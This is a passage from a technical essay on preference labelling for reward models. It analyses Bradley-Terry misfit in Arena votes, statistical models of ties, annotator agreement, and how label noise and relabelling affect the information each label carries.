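| B and C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88% |

The better response wins a majority in every pair. Yet the Bradley-Terry model, fitted to unlimited labels of this kind, ranks B first, with scores of 1.11 for B, 0.98 for A and 0 for C.

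The direct comparison puts A ahead of B by 0.4. The comparisons with C put B ahead of A by 1.6, because B leads C by 2.0 and A leads C by 0.4. Under the Bradley-Terry assumptions these two estimates should be equal apart from noise, so the fitted difference falls between them. The direct estimate gets about twice the weight of the indirect one, which combines the noise of two comparisons. A's fitted lead over B is therefore roughly (2 × 0.4 − 1.6)/3, or −0.27. This approximation works best for small log odds. The exact fit gives −0.12, which also puts B ahead.

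Annotators might behave like this if B and C followed the same outline, so that a step missing from C stood out, while A took a different approach that was harder to compare with either. B then wins 64 percent of its comparisons and A wins 60 percent, because annotators can easily see that B is better than C.

The result also depends on how often the developer compares each pair. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that when no scores fit the data exactly, Bradley-Terry training finds the scores whose predicted probabilities come closest on average, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. If the developer compared A with B twice as often as each of the other pairs, training on labels from the same annotators would rank A first.

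In this example the developer could at least detect that something is wrong, because the log odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A add up to 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log odds around every such loop add up to zero.

### Loops in Arena votes

Xing looked for such loops in 57,477 Arena comparisons of 64 AI models. Dropping ties, and then pairs of models with fewer than 100 votes, left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models. The part of the log odds that no set of scores can reproduce made up 4.2 percent of their weighted sum of squares. Chance alone would produce some of this, so Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from the Bradley-Terry model. The share averaged 2.5 percent in the simulations and was rarely as large as in the real votes (p = 0.008). This is good evidence that one score per model does not fully explain the votes.

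But the misfit is small. Using the best single score for each item loses 0.0034 bits of information per comparison about how people vote, or about 51 bits over all 15,001 votes. Part of that loss is sampling noise, and Xing's rough correction reduces it to 0.0013 bits per comparison. The evidence for a misfit also weakens to p = 0.06 on the same pairs if ties count as half a win for each side.

Loops can also arise without inattention. Arena pools votes from many people on many prompts, and pooled votes can form a loop even if every voter has consistent preferences and reads both responses carefully. If a third of voters rank the models A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Arena also decided which models to pair, and no individual loop stood out once Xing allowed for the number examined.

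A larger study, *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), analyzed 1.8 million Arena votes and found a more specific departure from the Bradley-Terry model. Voters favored the stronger of two closely related language models more often than the models' scores predicted. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7 percent of their 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3 percent. The log odds were 1.37 times as large as predicted between versions of one model, and 1.26 times as large between different sizes in one generation. The first figure falls to about 1.2 when ties are counted.

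This multiplier plays the same role in the formula as Xing's β. Taken at face value, a multiplier of 1.37 means that, for the same split of votes, a vote between two versions carries 1.88 times the usual Fisher information about the difference in their scores.

Bakshi and colleagues argue that their result counts against the attention account, which predicts less decisive votes when two options are hard to tell apart. The result does rule out the version of that account in which similar responses are harder to compare. But Xing's equation doesn't specify which pairs have a high β, and people may find it easier to notice one difference between two similar texts than to weigh ten differences between unlike ones. Unless attention is measured separately, the equation can fit either more or less decisive votes on similar pairs.

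The problem is minor for leaderboards, because about 89 percent of the votes are between unrelated models and correcting for family resemblance hardly changes the order. It could matter more for reward models, which often learn from pairs of responses by the same model, but Bakshi and colleagues don't settle whether it does. They found a multiplier of 1.17 for same-model pairs in the summarization labels from Stiennon and colleagues, but the effect wasn't clear in the training data alone.

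### Measuring attention with known gaps

The tilted-bar experiment can show how much attention participants paid because the experimenter set the angles, whereas Arena votes come without a known gap. With the gap measured in steps from −3 to 3, the 25 participants' choices followed a logistic curve with an average slope of 1.14, which is a direct estimate of β. Individual slopes ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. When the bars were one step apart, the least sensitive participant would choose correctly about 61 percent of the time and the most sensitive about 94 percent. Fisher information depends on the square of the slope, so near an even split, one choice by the most sensitive participant carried as much information about the gap as 36 choices by the least sensitive.

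Xing includes eyesight and effort in β along with attention, so the sixfold range doesn't show that some people were lazy. There was also a sign that participants defaulted to the bar they looked at longer. Each extra second spent looking at one bar rather than the other was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log odds of choosing it, nearly as much as one step of real difference. Looking may have influenced the choice, or people may have looked longer at the bar they were already going to choose.

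The symmetry argument explains why each choice carried 0.33 bits about direction but almost none about size, because either bar was equally likely to be closer to the target. Response time could still carry information about size, because swapping the bars changes which choice is correct but not how long the choice takes.

Psychologists have a model that explains why response time is related to the size of the reward gap. In the version that *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses, evidence for one option builds up noisily until it reaches a threshold, and the person then chooses. A larger reward gap makes the evidence build up faster, so the choice is both quicker and more reliable. A more cautious person has a higher threshold and takes longer over every pair. A label and a response time together can therefore help show whether a choice is reliable because the annotator is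 careful or because the pair is easy. *ResponseRank* (2025) cites studies in which response times tracked the differences in value that models had learned from choices alone, but it warns that the relationship is complex.

It is less clear that response times would reveal a hidden mistake in an expert comparison. The participants knew they were judging angles, and harder judgments took them longer. An expert who misses a false citation may choose the wrong memo quickly and confidently, and the short time would suggest a large gap in the wrong direction. Reading speed and memo length would also affect the time. To measure β for legal memos, a developer could mix in pairs with mistakes of known seriousness and count how often the experts catch them.

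## Ties: when a third answer adds information

Many comparison tasks let annotators call a tie. A label with three possible answers can have an entropy of up to log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits, compared with a maximum of 1 bit for two answers. In *Ideation Arena*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 105 computer scientists compare research proposals written by AI systems. On overall quality, the experts preferred A in 44.4 percent of comparisons, preferred B in 45.0 percent and called a tie in 10.6 percent. A label with those probabilities has an entropy of 1.38 bits.

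As with the coin-toss label, the extra entropy isn't necessarily information. A three-way label still carries at most 1 bit about which response is better, because there are only two possible orders. Any further information must be about something else, such as how much better that response is.

A tie carries information about the size of the quality gap between two responses. Suppose each response is equally likely to be the better one, and the gap is equally likely to be 0.2 or 2. A forced choice then carries no information about the size of the gap. If annotators can call ties, and do so more often when the gap is small, a label might carry about 0.03 bits about its size.

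But when an annotator answers "tie", the learner loses any weak leaning the annotator had. Results in *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) give a rough idea of how much information such a leaning carries. GPT-4.1, used as a judge, called ties on only 4.25 percent of questions. Where people had picked a winner, it picked the same one 2,298 times and the other one 1,102 times. A method that checks responses for key facts picked winners less often, matching people's choice 1,862 times and reversing it 817 times. GPT-4.1 thus had 436 more matches and 285 more reversals, so about 60 percent of its additional verdicts matched people's choices. A guess with that accuracy carries about 0.03 bits about which response people prefer.

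### Two models of a tie

Rao and Kupper extended the Bradley-Terry model to ties in 1967. In their model, an annotator perceives the reward gap with some noise and calls a tie if the perceived gap is smaller than a threshold, α:

- P(A wins) = σ(gap − α)
- P(B wins) = σ(−gap − α)
- P(tie) = whatever remains

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) traces the threshold to Rao and Kupper's concern that some judges can't perceive small differences.

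Davidson's model, from 1970, starts from the odds. It keeps the Bradley-Terry odds between a win for A and a win for B, and makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning chances (the square root of their product). If π is e raised to a response's score, the three outcomes have the proportions

A wins : B wins : tie = π_A : π_B : ν√(π_A π_B)

where ν controls how common ties are. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, write the model in this form.

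In both models, ties become rarer as the gap between the responses grows. The table shows the results of both models for a pair on which 80 percent of annotators would choose A if ties were not allowed. Both models are set so that a third of comparisons between equal responses end in a tie.

| | Forced choice | Rao-Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | 80% | 67% | 57% |
| Tie | – | 22% | 29% |
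| B wins | 20% | 11% | 14% |
| A's share of the wins | 80% | 86% | 80% |
| Bits about which response is better | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.20 |

Under the Rao-Kupper model, the tie option removes mostly unreliable verdicts, because annotators who perceive a small gap are the most likely to be wrong about which item is better. The remaining verdicts are more accurate, and together they carry more information than the full set would have without a tie option. Under the Davidson model, the tie option reduces the number of verdicts without making the remaining ones more accurate.

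Davidson's model works as if the annotator first decided whether to choose at all, and then chose with the usual Bradley-Terry odds. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, use a similar two-step model for AI judges that explain how two texts differ. The first step is whether the judge mentions a feature, and the second is which text wins on it. A larger difference makes a mention more likely, so not mentioning a feature is evidence of a small difference.

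### Near-equal responses

A forced choice between two equal responses has a Fisher information of 0.25 about the gap between them. To calculate the information with a tie as a third outcome, we square the rate at which each outcome's probability changes with the gap, divide by that probability, and add the results. The tie probability peaks at a gap of zero, so its rate of change there is zero and only the two wins contribute to the sum.

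Let t be the tie rate for equal responses. Under Rao-Kupper, set F = (1 + t)/2. Each response then wins with probability 1 − F, which changes at a rate of F(1 − F), so the Fisher information is

2 × [F(1 − F)]² / (1 − F) = 2F²(1 − F)

Under Davidson, each response wins with probability (1 − t)/2, which changes at a rate of (1 − t)/4. The Fisher information is

2 × [(1 − t)/4]² / [(1 − t)/2] = (1 − t)/4

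| Tie rate for equal responses | Rao-Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 10% | 0.272 | 0.225 |
| 20% | 0.288 | 0.200 |
| 33% | 0.296 | 0.167 |
| 50% | 0.281 | 0.125 |
| 62% | 0.250 | 0.095 |
| 80% | 0.162 | 0.050 |

Under the Rao-Kupper model, the tie option helps most when a third of near-equal comparisons end in a tie. A thousand labels then carry as much information as about 1,185 forced choices. Above about 62 percent ties, forcing a choice would be better because annotators are withholding too many useful leanings. Under the Davidson model, a thousand labels with a one-third tie rate carry only as much information as 667 forced choices, and each additional tie reduces the information further.

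The contrast is weaker for wide gaps, where the lack of a tie is evidence of a large difference. On a pair that would split 90 to 10, a forced choice has a Fisher information of 0.09. With the tie option set as before, the information rises to 0.15 under Rao-Kupper and to 0.098 under Davidson. So even under Davidson, ties can help measure a large gap, although they always reduce the information about its direction.

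A developer could test which model fits better by giving the same pairs to two groups of annotators and letting only one group call ties. On pairs where the forced-choice group prefers A 80 percent of the time, Rao-Kupper predicts that A will get 86 percent of the other group's decisive labels, and Davidson predicts 80 percent. About a thousand decisive labels from each group should be enough to distinguish the two models, provided the tie option doesn't change how carefully people read.

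### Forcing, dropping, splitting or modeling ties

Developers can avoid ties by forcing a choice. If they allow ties, they can drop them, count each one as half a win for each response, or fit a model that includes them. The next table compares these options for nearly equal responses when a third of comparisons would end in a tie. Each cell gives the fitted gap as a multiple of the true gap, followed by the Fisher information per comparison collected.

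| Treatment | If Rao-Kupper is right | If Davidson is right |
|---|---|---|
| Force a choice, and annotators follow their leaning | 1.00, 0.250 | 1.00, 0.250 |
| Force a choice, and annotators toss a coin instead of calling a tie | 0.89, 0.198 | 0.67, 0.111 |
| Drop ties | 1.33, 0.296 | 1.00, 0.167 |
| Count half a win each | 0.89, 0.296 | 0.67, 0.167 |
| Fit the correct tie model | 1.00, 0.296 | 1.00, 0.167 |

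For near-equal pairs, dropping ties instead of modeling them loses no information, because those ties carry no information about small changes in the gap. At wider gaps, dropping ties does lose information. For the 90-to-10 pair under Rao-Kupper, the Fisher information is 0.063 without the ties and 0.15 with them.

The shrinking and stretching are harmful only if they differ between kinds of comparisons, since the Bradley-Terry scale is arbitrary. Suppose half of near-equal math comparisons end in a tie, but only a tenth of poetry comparisons do. If the Rao-Kupper model holds and the developer counts ties as half wins, a small quality gap in math will look about a quarter smaller than the same gap in poetry. A reward model trained on these labels could then give up too much quality in math for a small gain in poetry.

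Whether forcing a choice distorts the gap depends on what annotators do when they would rather call a tie. In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) assume the Rao-Kupper model and that these annotators choose at random, and prove that the fitted gap is then too small. A true gap of 0.85 shrinks to 0.76 if annotators would call a third of equally good pairs ties, and to 0.49 if they would call two thirds ties. But in Rao and Kupper's account, these annotators still perceive a small difference, one too small to reach the threshold. If they follow that perception when forced to choose, their labels fit the ordinary Bradley-Terry model and the gap is not distorted.

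The summarization study found that low-confidence labels were worth keeping, which suggests that people often do have a useful leaning. When Liu and colleagues corrected for the shrinkage on an existing dataset without ties, a small model's accuracy at predicting held-out labels rose from 53.3 to 60.4 percent with the best of three settings. The gain is only weak evidence that annotators had been choosing at random, because the correction also acts like a margin, a known training technique that requires the chosen response to win by a set amount.

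### Training on ties

Chen, Yang and colleagues tested both tie models in direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. They kept the near-equal pairs that developers often discard before using DPO, and set both tie models so that equal responses tie half the time.

The Chinese-to-English translation pairs came from 32 generated versions of each sentence, which were scored automatically. The best and worst versions formed a clear pair, and the two different versions with the closest scores formed a tied pair, which gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind. For summarization, an initial DPO model was used to find the most closely matched pair for each post, and about 14,000 pairs were treated as ties.

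Ordinary DPO has no tie label, so it had to treat one response in each tied pair as the winner, and adding these pairs made its outputs worse. Training on the same pairs with either tie model gave outputs about as good as those from ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs alone, and the trained model stayed closer to the original model.

Training on ties mainly improved the models' ability to recognize ties. When held-out translation pairs were classified with the Rao-Kupper rule, a model trained only on clear pairs got 87 percent of clear pairs right but only 33 percent of tied ones. Training with ties and the Rao-Kupper model changed these figures to 75 and 72 percent. Overall accuracy was nearly the same for Davidson (73.8 percent) and Rao-Kupper (73.1 percent), so the experiment gives little reason to prefer either. It also can't show how annotators decide to call a tie, because automatic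 scores determined which pairs counted as tied.

Annotators can vary a lot in when they call a tie. Liu and colleagues used two AI models to find ties in the same dataset of over 160,000 pairs, and Llama found 847 while Qwen found 3,553. If human annotators differ this much, a tie from one could mean something quite different from a tie from another, and a single threshold for everyone would fit badly.

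### What a draw on Arena means

Ties are common on Arena. They made up 31 percent of the comparisons in Xing's dataset, before Xing removed them to look for loops, and 20.4 percent of the 1.37 million comparisons that Ameli and colleagues analyzed.

Many rating systems treat a draw as evidence that two AI models are equally good, and move their ratings closer together. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, using three Arena datasets of 106,000, 24,000 and 30,000 comparisons. They went through the votes in order and predicted each result, including draws, from the current ratings. Ignoring draws when updating the ratings made the predictions more accurate in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and rating system. The average relative gain was 0.5 to 3 percent, depending on the system. Leaving out the same number of randomly chosen votes made almost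 no difference, so the gain didn't come from using fewer votes.

Draws were more closely related to the question than to the difference in ratings. Among 3,000 questions that GPT-4.1 scored for difficulty and subjectivity, draws were 37 percent more likely on the easiest questions and 35 percent more likely on the most objective ones. A small difference in ratings hardly predicted a draw. Even in the tenth of comparisons with the largest differences, draws were only 4 to 11 percent less likely.

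*Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) applies both tie models to right-or-wrong results, where two AI models tie when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right half the time and their mistakes are independent, they tie on 50 percent of questions. If each is right 90 percent of the time, they tie on 82 percent. The two AI models are as good as each other in both cases, so the tie rate rises only because the questions are easier.

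The voters' ties can still be informative. If both AI models correctly name the capital of France, a voter who calls a tie is right about those two responses, even if one model is much better at chemistry. The tie is weak evidence about the gap between the models but strong evidence about the gap between the responses, which is what a reward model has to learn. Tang and colleagues' result is therefore a stronger reason to discount draws on a leaderboard than to drop them from training data.

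Ameli and colleagues also found that tie rates depend on more than the difference in scores. With a single tie parameter, the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models both had errors of more than 10 percent on tie outcomes. Letting each AI model contribute its own tendency to tie reduced the error about a hundredfold. But the top of the ranking hardly changed, so a leaderboard can rank the best AI models well even when its statistical model fits ties poorly.

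A tie can also hide whether both responses are good or bad. In Ideation Arena, experts could mark a pair as "Both Bad", which the main analysis counts as a tie. The six lowest-ranked systems received this verdict in 4.5 percent of their comparisons on average, and the six highest-ranked in 0.4 percent. The ranking stayed almost unchanged when "Both Bad" was counted instead as a loss by both systems to an imaginary acceptable proposal, but the verdict carries information about absolute quality that an ordinary tie doesn't.

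### How ties change agreement rates

For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. On the first part, two people gave the same verdict 63 percent of the time with ties counted as a third answer and 81 percent with ties left out. On the second part, the rates were 67 and 82 percent.

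For the first part, leaving out ties reduces the comparisons from 721 to 479. The two rates then imply that both people called a tie in about 9 percent of comparisons, only one did in 24 percent, and the two chose opposite winners in 13 percent. We can use these shares to calculate what other scoring rules would give.

| How ties count | Agreement rate |
|---|---|
| A tie matches only another tie | 63% |
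| Each person who called a tie tosses a coin | 71% |
| A tie and a win count as half an agreement | 75% |
| Leave out every comparison with a tie | 81% |

The agreement rate for the same people reading the same answers therefore ranges from 63 to 81 percent, depending on how ties are counted. GDPval's 70.8 percent uses the half-agreement rule, so the comparable MT-Bench figure is 75 percent.

If A and B are equally likely to win, one person's three-way label carries about 0.25 bits of information about another person's label. About 0.05 bits are about whether the other person will call a tie, and the remaining 0.20 are about which answer that person will choose if neither of them calls a tie. If people tossed a coin instead of calling a tie, a label would carry only 0.13 bits about the other person's choice.

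Leaving out ties gives a higher figure, 0.30 bits per remaining label, but only because it removes a third of the comparisons, probably the harder ones. The conversion formula turns 81 percent agreement into a label accuracy of 89 percent, which at best describes the easier two thirds of the data.

The study's main result, that GPT-4 agrees with people over 80 percent of the time, also excludes ties. On first-part comparisons, they agreed 85 percent of the time without ties and 66 percent with them. Some of GPT-4's ties came from position bias. The researchers had it judge each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and recorded a tie if its verdict changed. Such a tie might mean the answers were close, or only that GPT-4 picked whichever came first.

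Ideation Arena's agreement rate is harder to interpret because the reported figures seem to conflict. Chen, Zhao and colleagues report 56.8 percent agreement on overall quality across 3,888 comparisons that at least two experts judged, counting ties as half votes. Chance would give about 50.6 percent. But they also report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61, which with 10.6 percent ties would normally mean half-vote agreement of at least 77 percent. The best AI judge matched the experts 72.6 percent of the time under the same scoring, but if the experts agreed with each other only 56.8 percent of the time, even a perfect judge could reach only about 68 percent on the same pairs. The reported agreement rate may therefore be too low, or ties may have been much more common on the pairs that several experts judged. Depending on which figure is right, these experts agreed only slightly more often than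 chance or about as well as GDPval's experts did.

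## Repeating a label or labelling a new pair

A developer who can afford three more expert labels could collect all three on one pair of responses, or one on each of three new pairs. Suppose each label is 80 percent accurate, mistakes are independent, and either response in a pair is equally likely to be better. One label then carries 0.278 bits about which response is better, by the channel formula. Three labels on the same pair carry 0.594 bits, while one label on each of three unrelated pairs carries 0.834 bits in total.

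| Labels | All on one pair, in bits | Added by the last label | Each on a different pair, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.278 | 0.278 | 0.278 |
| 2 | 0.461 | 0.182 | 0.556 |
| 3 | 0.594 | 0.133 | 0.834 |
| 4 | 0.691 | 0.097 | 1.112 |
| 5 | 0.764 | 0.073 | 1.390 |

The second label on a pair adds less information than the first because the first partly predicts it. The two labels match 68 percent of the time, so once the first is known, the second has an entropy of only 0.904 bits instead of 1. Annotator mistakes account for 0.722 bits of each label's entropy, so the second label adds 0.182 bits about the true preference.

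The larger total for separate pairs isn't always more useful. A publisher choosing between two particular answers learns nothing from labels on unrelated pairs.

The value of a third label depends on the first two. If they agree, they are already 94 percent likely to be correct, and a third adds only 0.065 bits. If they disagree, they cancel out, and a third adds 0.278 bits, as much as the first label on a new pair. So a developer who has run out of new pairs should get a third label for the pairs on which the first two annotators disagreed. This advice assumes that all pairs are equally hard. If annotators disagree because they are equally likely to choose either response, the third label carries no information either.

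Returns can fall faster than in this example. In *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026) used three datasets in which several annotators had labelled the emotion in each line of dialogue, and predicted one annotator's label from the labels others gave to the same line. The first of these labels reduced the prediction error by 0.84, 0.83 and 0.26 bits in the three datasets, and the second by a further 0.32, 0.27 and 0.10 bits, or about a third as much. If preference labels were 80 percent accurate, the second would give about half as much information as the first about another annotator's label. Wen and colleagues point out that reductions in a fitted model's error only approximate the information in the labels, because the model may fit better at one stage than at another.

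### When new pairs are the better purchase

Labelling new pairs is usually better than relabelling old ones for finding out which of two models is more accurate. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves that, with a large enough budget, one label per item identifies the better of two binary classifiers more reliably than majority votes on fewer items. A reward model that picks one response from each pair is a binary classifier, so the result applies to comparisons of reward models.

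At 80 percent accuracy, a label's edge over a coin toss (the chance it is right minus the chance it is wrong) is 0.6. A majority vote of three raises the edge to 0.792, which is 1.32 times as large. Using the same number of labels on three times as many pairs improves the ratio of signal to sampling noise by a factor of √3, or about 1.73. A vote of three never multiplies the edge by more than 1.5, so labelling new pairs is better at any accuracy.

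For training, *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) reaches a similar conclusion when examples are cheap, annotations are expensive and annotators are good enough. But under the table's assumptions, a second label on an old pair gives more bits per dollar than a first label on a new pair if preparing the new pair costs more than about half the price of a label. That could easily happen if a professional has to write one of the responses.

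A developer can also run short of examples. *ActiveLab* (2023) tested this situation with simulated annotators, 500 examples that already had labels and 1,500 that didn't. Relabelling appeared vital when more than 20 percent of labels were wrong.

Dorner and Hardt also assume that each label comes from a newly drawn annotator. In practice, one annotator may label hundreds of pairs and bring the same habits to all of them. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) finds that accounting for such habits raises the best number of annotators per item from 40 to 100 in one dataset and from 9 to 20 in another. So a developer who collects one label per pair should still spread the pairs over many annotators.

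### What repeated labels can measure

Repeated labels can be used to estimate the noise, which single labels on unrelated pairs can't provide without further assumptions. The share of annotators who prefer A also helps measure the reward gap, but three votes measure that share only roughly. If 70 percent of annotators would choose A, a majority of three annotators will still choose B about 22 percent of the time.

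Developers often reduce the votes to a majority label, which discards some information. With 80 percent accurate annotators, the majority is right 98 percent of the time after a 3–0 vote but only 80 percent of the time after a 2–1 vote, the same as a single label. The majority label alone carries 0.518 bits about which response is better, compared with 0.594 for the full vote count.

A soft label keeps the share of votes, so a 2–1 vote for A becomes 0.67. Bradley-Terry training on that label alone gives a score gap of 0.69, at which the model gives A a two-thirds chance. With a majority label for A, the gap would keep growing without limit. Training on the soft label is equivalent to training on the three votes separately with equal weight, so its advantage over the majority label comes entirely from keeping the dissenting vote.

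Developers can use the same share in different ways. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) multiplies the score difference in DPO's training objective by 2p − 1, where p is the soft label, so a 95 percent label has nearly its full effect and an even split has none. This produced better responses than the existing method of training the model to match p, especially when most labels indicated only a moderate preference. The soft labels came from an AI model, though, so the experiments don't show how well the method works with shares based on a few human votes.

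As with Xing's attention factor, even a perfectly measured share doesn't separate the size of the gap from the amount of noise. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) study reward models that predict both an average score and a spread for each response. They prove that two coarse judgments of each response, such as whether it is acceptable and whether it is good, provide the missing information.

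### How noise multiplies the labels needed

Suppose each label flips at random with probability ε, whichever pair it describes. If annotators would choose A with probability P without the flips, *ROPO* (2024) shows that a model trained with ordinary DPO on the noisy labels learns the probability

P + (1 − 2P)ε

This equals ½ + (1 − 2ε)(P − ½), so the flips multiply P's distance from one half by 1 − 2ε. Sampling error falls only with the square root of the number of labels, so making up for the smaller signal takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels.

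| Flip rate, ε | Signal that remains, 1 − 2ε | Labels needed, compared with no flips |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.25 times |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 times |

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, prove a guarantee that follows the same rule. For a simplified class of models, they show that the gap between the trained model's performance and the best possible is at most on the order of

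1/(1 − 2ε) × √(d/n)

where d is the number of parameters and n the number of labels. Keeping this limit constant as ε rises requires n to grow by 1/(1 − 2ε)².

Their method assumes the developer knows the flip rate ε, and corrects for the flips by subtracting part of the loss for the opposite label. At ε = 0.2, it takes 1.33 times the loss for the recorded label and subtracts 0.33 times the loss for the opposite label. On average, this equals the loss without flips. The correction removes the bias toward one half, but it can't restore the information lost to the flips, so the developer still needs more labels.

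The rule is exact for estimating the reward gap when the responses are nearly equal and ε is known. For wider gaps, it underestimates the number of labels needed. On a pair that would split 90 to 10 without flips, a flip rate of 20 percent multiplies the labels needed by 5.9, compared with 2.8 under the rule, because labels on such a pair vary so little without flips that the flips add most of the noise.

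The rule also suggests that a label at a tenth of the price of an error-free one is the better purchase if its flip rate is below 34 percent. But the best choice can depend on the budget. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) compared $1 high-quality labels with 10-cent weak ones on five classification tasks. The weak labels were best for budgets up to $64, a mixture was best from $256 to $1,024, and the high-quality labels were best above that. A likely reason is that extra weak labels stop helping once the model has learned what it can from them, including their consistent mistakes.

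### Putting ten responses in order

Ten responses have 10! possible orders, or 3,628,800. If all are equally likely, finding the right one takes log₂(10!) = 21.8 bits, so a method that always succeeds needs at least 22 error-free comparisons in the worst case. At 80 percent accuracy, each comparison carries at most 0.278 bits about the order, so near-certain success takes at least 79 comparisons. At an hour per comparison, that is about two weeks of full-time work.

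Ten responses form only 45 different pairs. Comparing each pair once would give at most 12.5 bits, which is too few to sort the responses reliably, so some pairs must be labelled more than once even though new pairs are usually more informative.

The figure of 79 is a floor, and real sorting takes more. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, prove that for long lists of n items, the number of comparisons needed approaches

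[1/(1 − H(ε)) + 1/((1 − 2ε) log₂((1 − ε)/ε))] × n log₂ n

At ε = 0.2, the first term is 3.60 and the second is 0.83, for a total of 4.43. The first covers the information needed to place each item roughly. The second covers the extra comparisons needed to confirm the order of neighbors, since one mistaken swap makes the whole order wrong. Confirming neighbors adds about 23 percent to the information minimum for a long list, though the formula isn't precise for a list of ten.

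Gu and Xu also show that a developer can repeat a comparison more efficiently by collecting labels until one response leads by a set number of votes, rather than fixing the number of labels in advance. With 80 percent accurate labels, stopping at a four-vote lead brings the chance of error below 1 percent and takes fewer than seven labels on average. A fixed majority vote would need 13 labels to get below 1 percent.

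These figures assume that every comparison has the same error rate and that repeated labels are independent. Neighbors in a ranking are usually the closest in quality, so annotators are likely to make more mistakes on the pairs that need confirming.

### What happens when researchers flip labels

In experiments, reward models seem to tolerate noise better than the rule suggests. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) randomly flipped labels in four preference datasets and trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on the altered data. With 30 percent of labels flipped, the models kept 78.9 to 95.4 percent of their peak accuracy.

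Reporting accuracy as a percentage of its peak understates the loss, because random guessing scores 50 percent. If a model's peak accuracy is 70 percent, random guessing reaches 71 percent of that peak. A model that keeps 78.9 percent of its peak is about 55 percent accurate, so it has lost about three quarters of its advantage over chance.

The results are still compatible with the rule. Flipping 30 percent of labels should have the same effect as dividing the dataset size by 6.25, or halving it about 2.6 times. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the safety dataset where more data helped most, each doubling improved accuracy by 2.4 to 4.7 percent, so the flips should lower accuracy by roughly 6 to 12 percent. The models lost about 6 to 15 percent of their peak accuracy. Where extra labels improve accuracy less, losing most of the labels' information also lowers it less.

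Random flips pull predictions toward 50 percent without reversing them. If annotators would choose A 90 percent of the time, flipping 30 percent of labels reduces that to 66 percent. A 60 percent preference becomes 54 percent. A still wins in both cases, and accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher score. As Shen and colleagues flipped more labels, their reward models' predictions likewise gathered around 50 percent. With a small dataset, chance could still reverse some of these weakened preferences.

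Noise distorts the sizes of the gaps more than their directions. The fitted gap falls from 2.20 to 0.66 for the 90 percent preference and from 0.41 to 0.16 for the 60 percent one. With this noise, annotators choose A at most 70 percent of the time, however much better it is, so the fitted gap cannot exceed 0.85. A reward model trained on these labels could rank responses well and still underestimate how much worse a serious mistake is than a minor one.

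### Mistakes that don't average out

When annotators are usually wrong about a particular kind of pair, ε is above one half for those pairs, so 1 − 2ε in the flip formula is negative and the learned preference reverses. More labels then make the model more confident in the wrong answer.

When annotators are more likely to be wrong than right about a pair, voting makes the label less accurate. If each annotator has a 40 percent chance of being right, a majority of three is right 35 percent of the time and a majority of 15 only 21 percent. Dorner and Hardt give the extreme case, in which annotators are always right about some items and always wrong about others, so voting changes nothing. New pairs don't help either if annotators make the same mistake on them. A reward model trained on a thousand labels that favor fluent but false answers will learn to favor fluency.

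*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million uncurated preference pairs brought almost no improvement, while 290,000 curated pairs were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to beat the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion. Curation changes which pairs are in the data as well as how accurate their labels are, so wrong labels may not be the only reason the uncurated pairs helped so little.

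### Noise that varies from pair to pair

Assuming that every label has the same chance of being flipped is a simplification. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead simulates teachers whose error rate depends on what they are comparing, such as teachers who make more mistakes when two pieces of behavior are similar.

Knowing which labels are noisier can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose half of all labels never flip and the other half flip 40 percent of the time, for an average of 20 percent. For near-equal pairs, a learner needs 2.8 times as many labels as without noise if it can't tell the two halves apart, but only 1.9 times as many if it can and gives the noisy half less weight.

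It is hard to tell which labels are noisy. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* estimates that the share of noisy labels in preference datasets ranges from 1.4 percent in PKU-SafeRLHF to 47.8 percent in SHP. The estimates come from Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that conflict with a model's predictions. Nobody rechecked the flagged labels by hand, so some may be differences in taste or correct judgments that the model failed to predict. If 47.8 percent of SHP's labels were random flips, the dataset would need about 500 times as many labels to make up for them.

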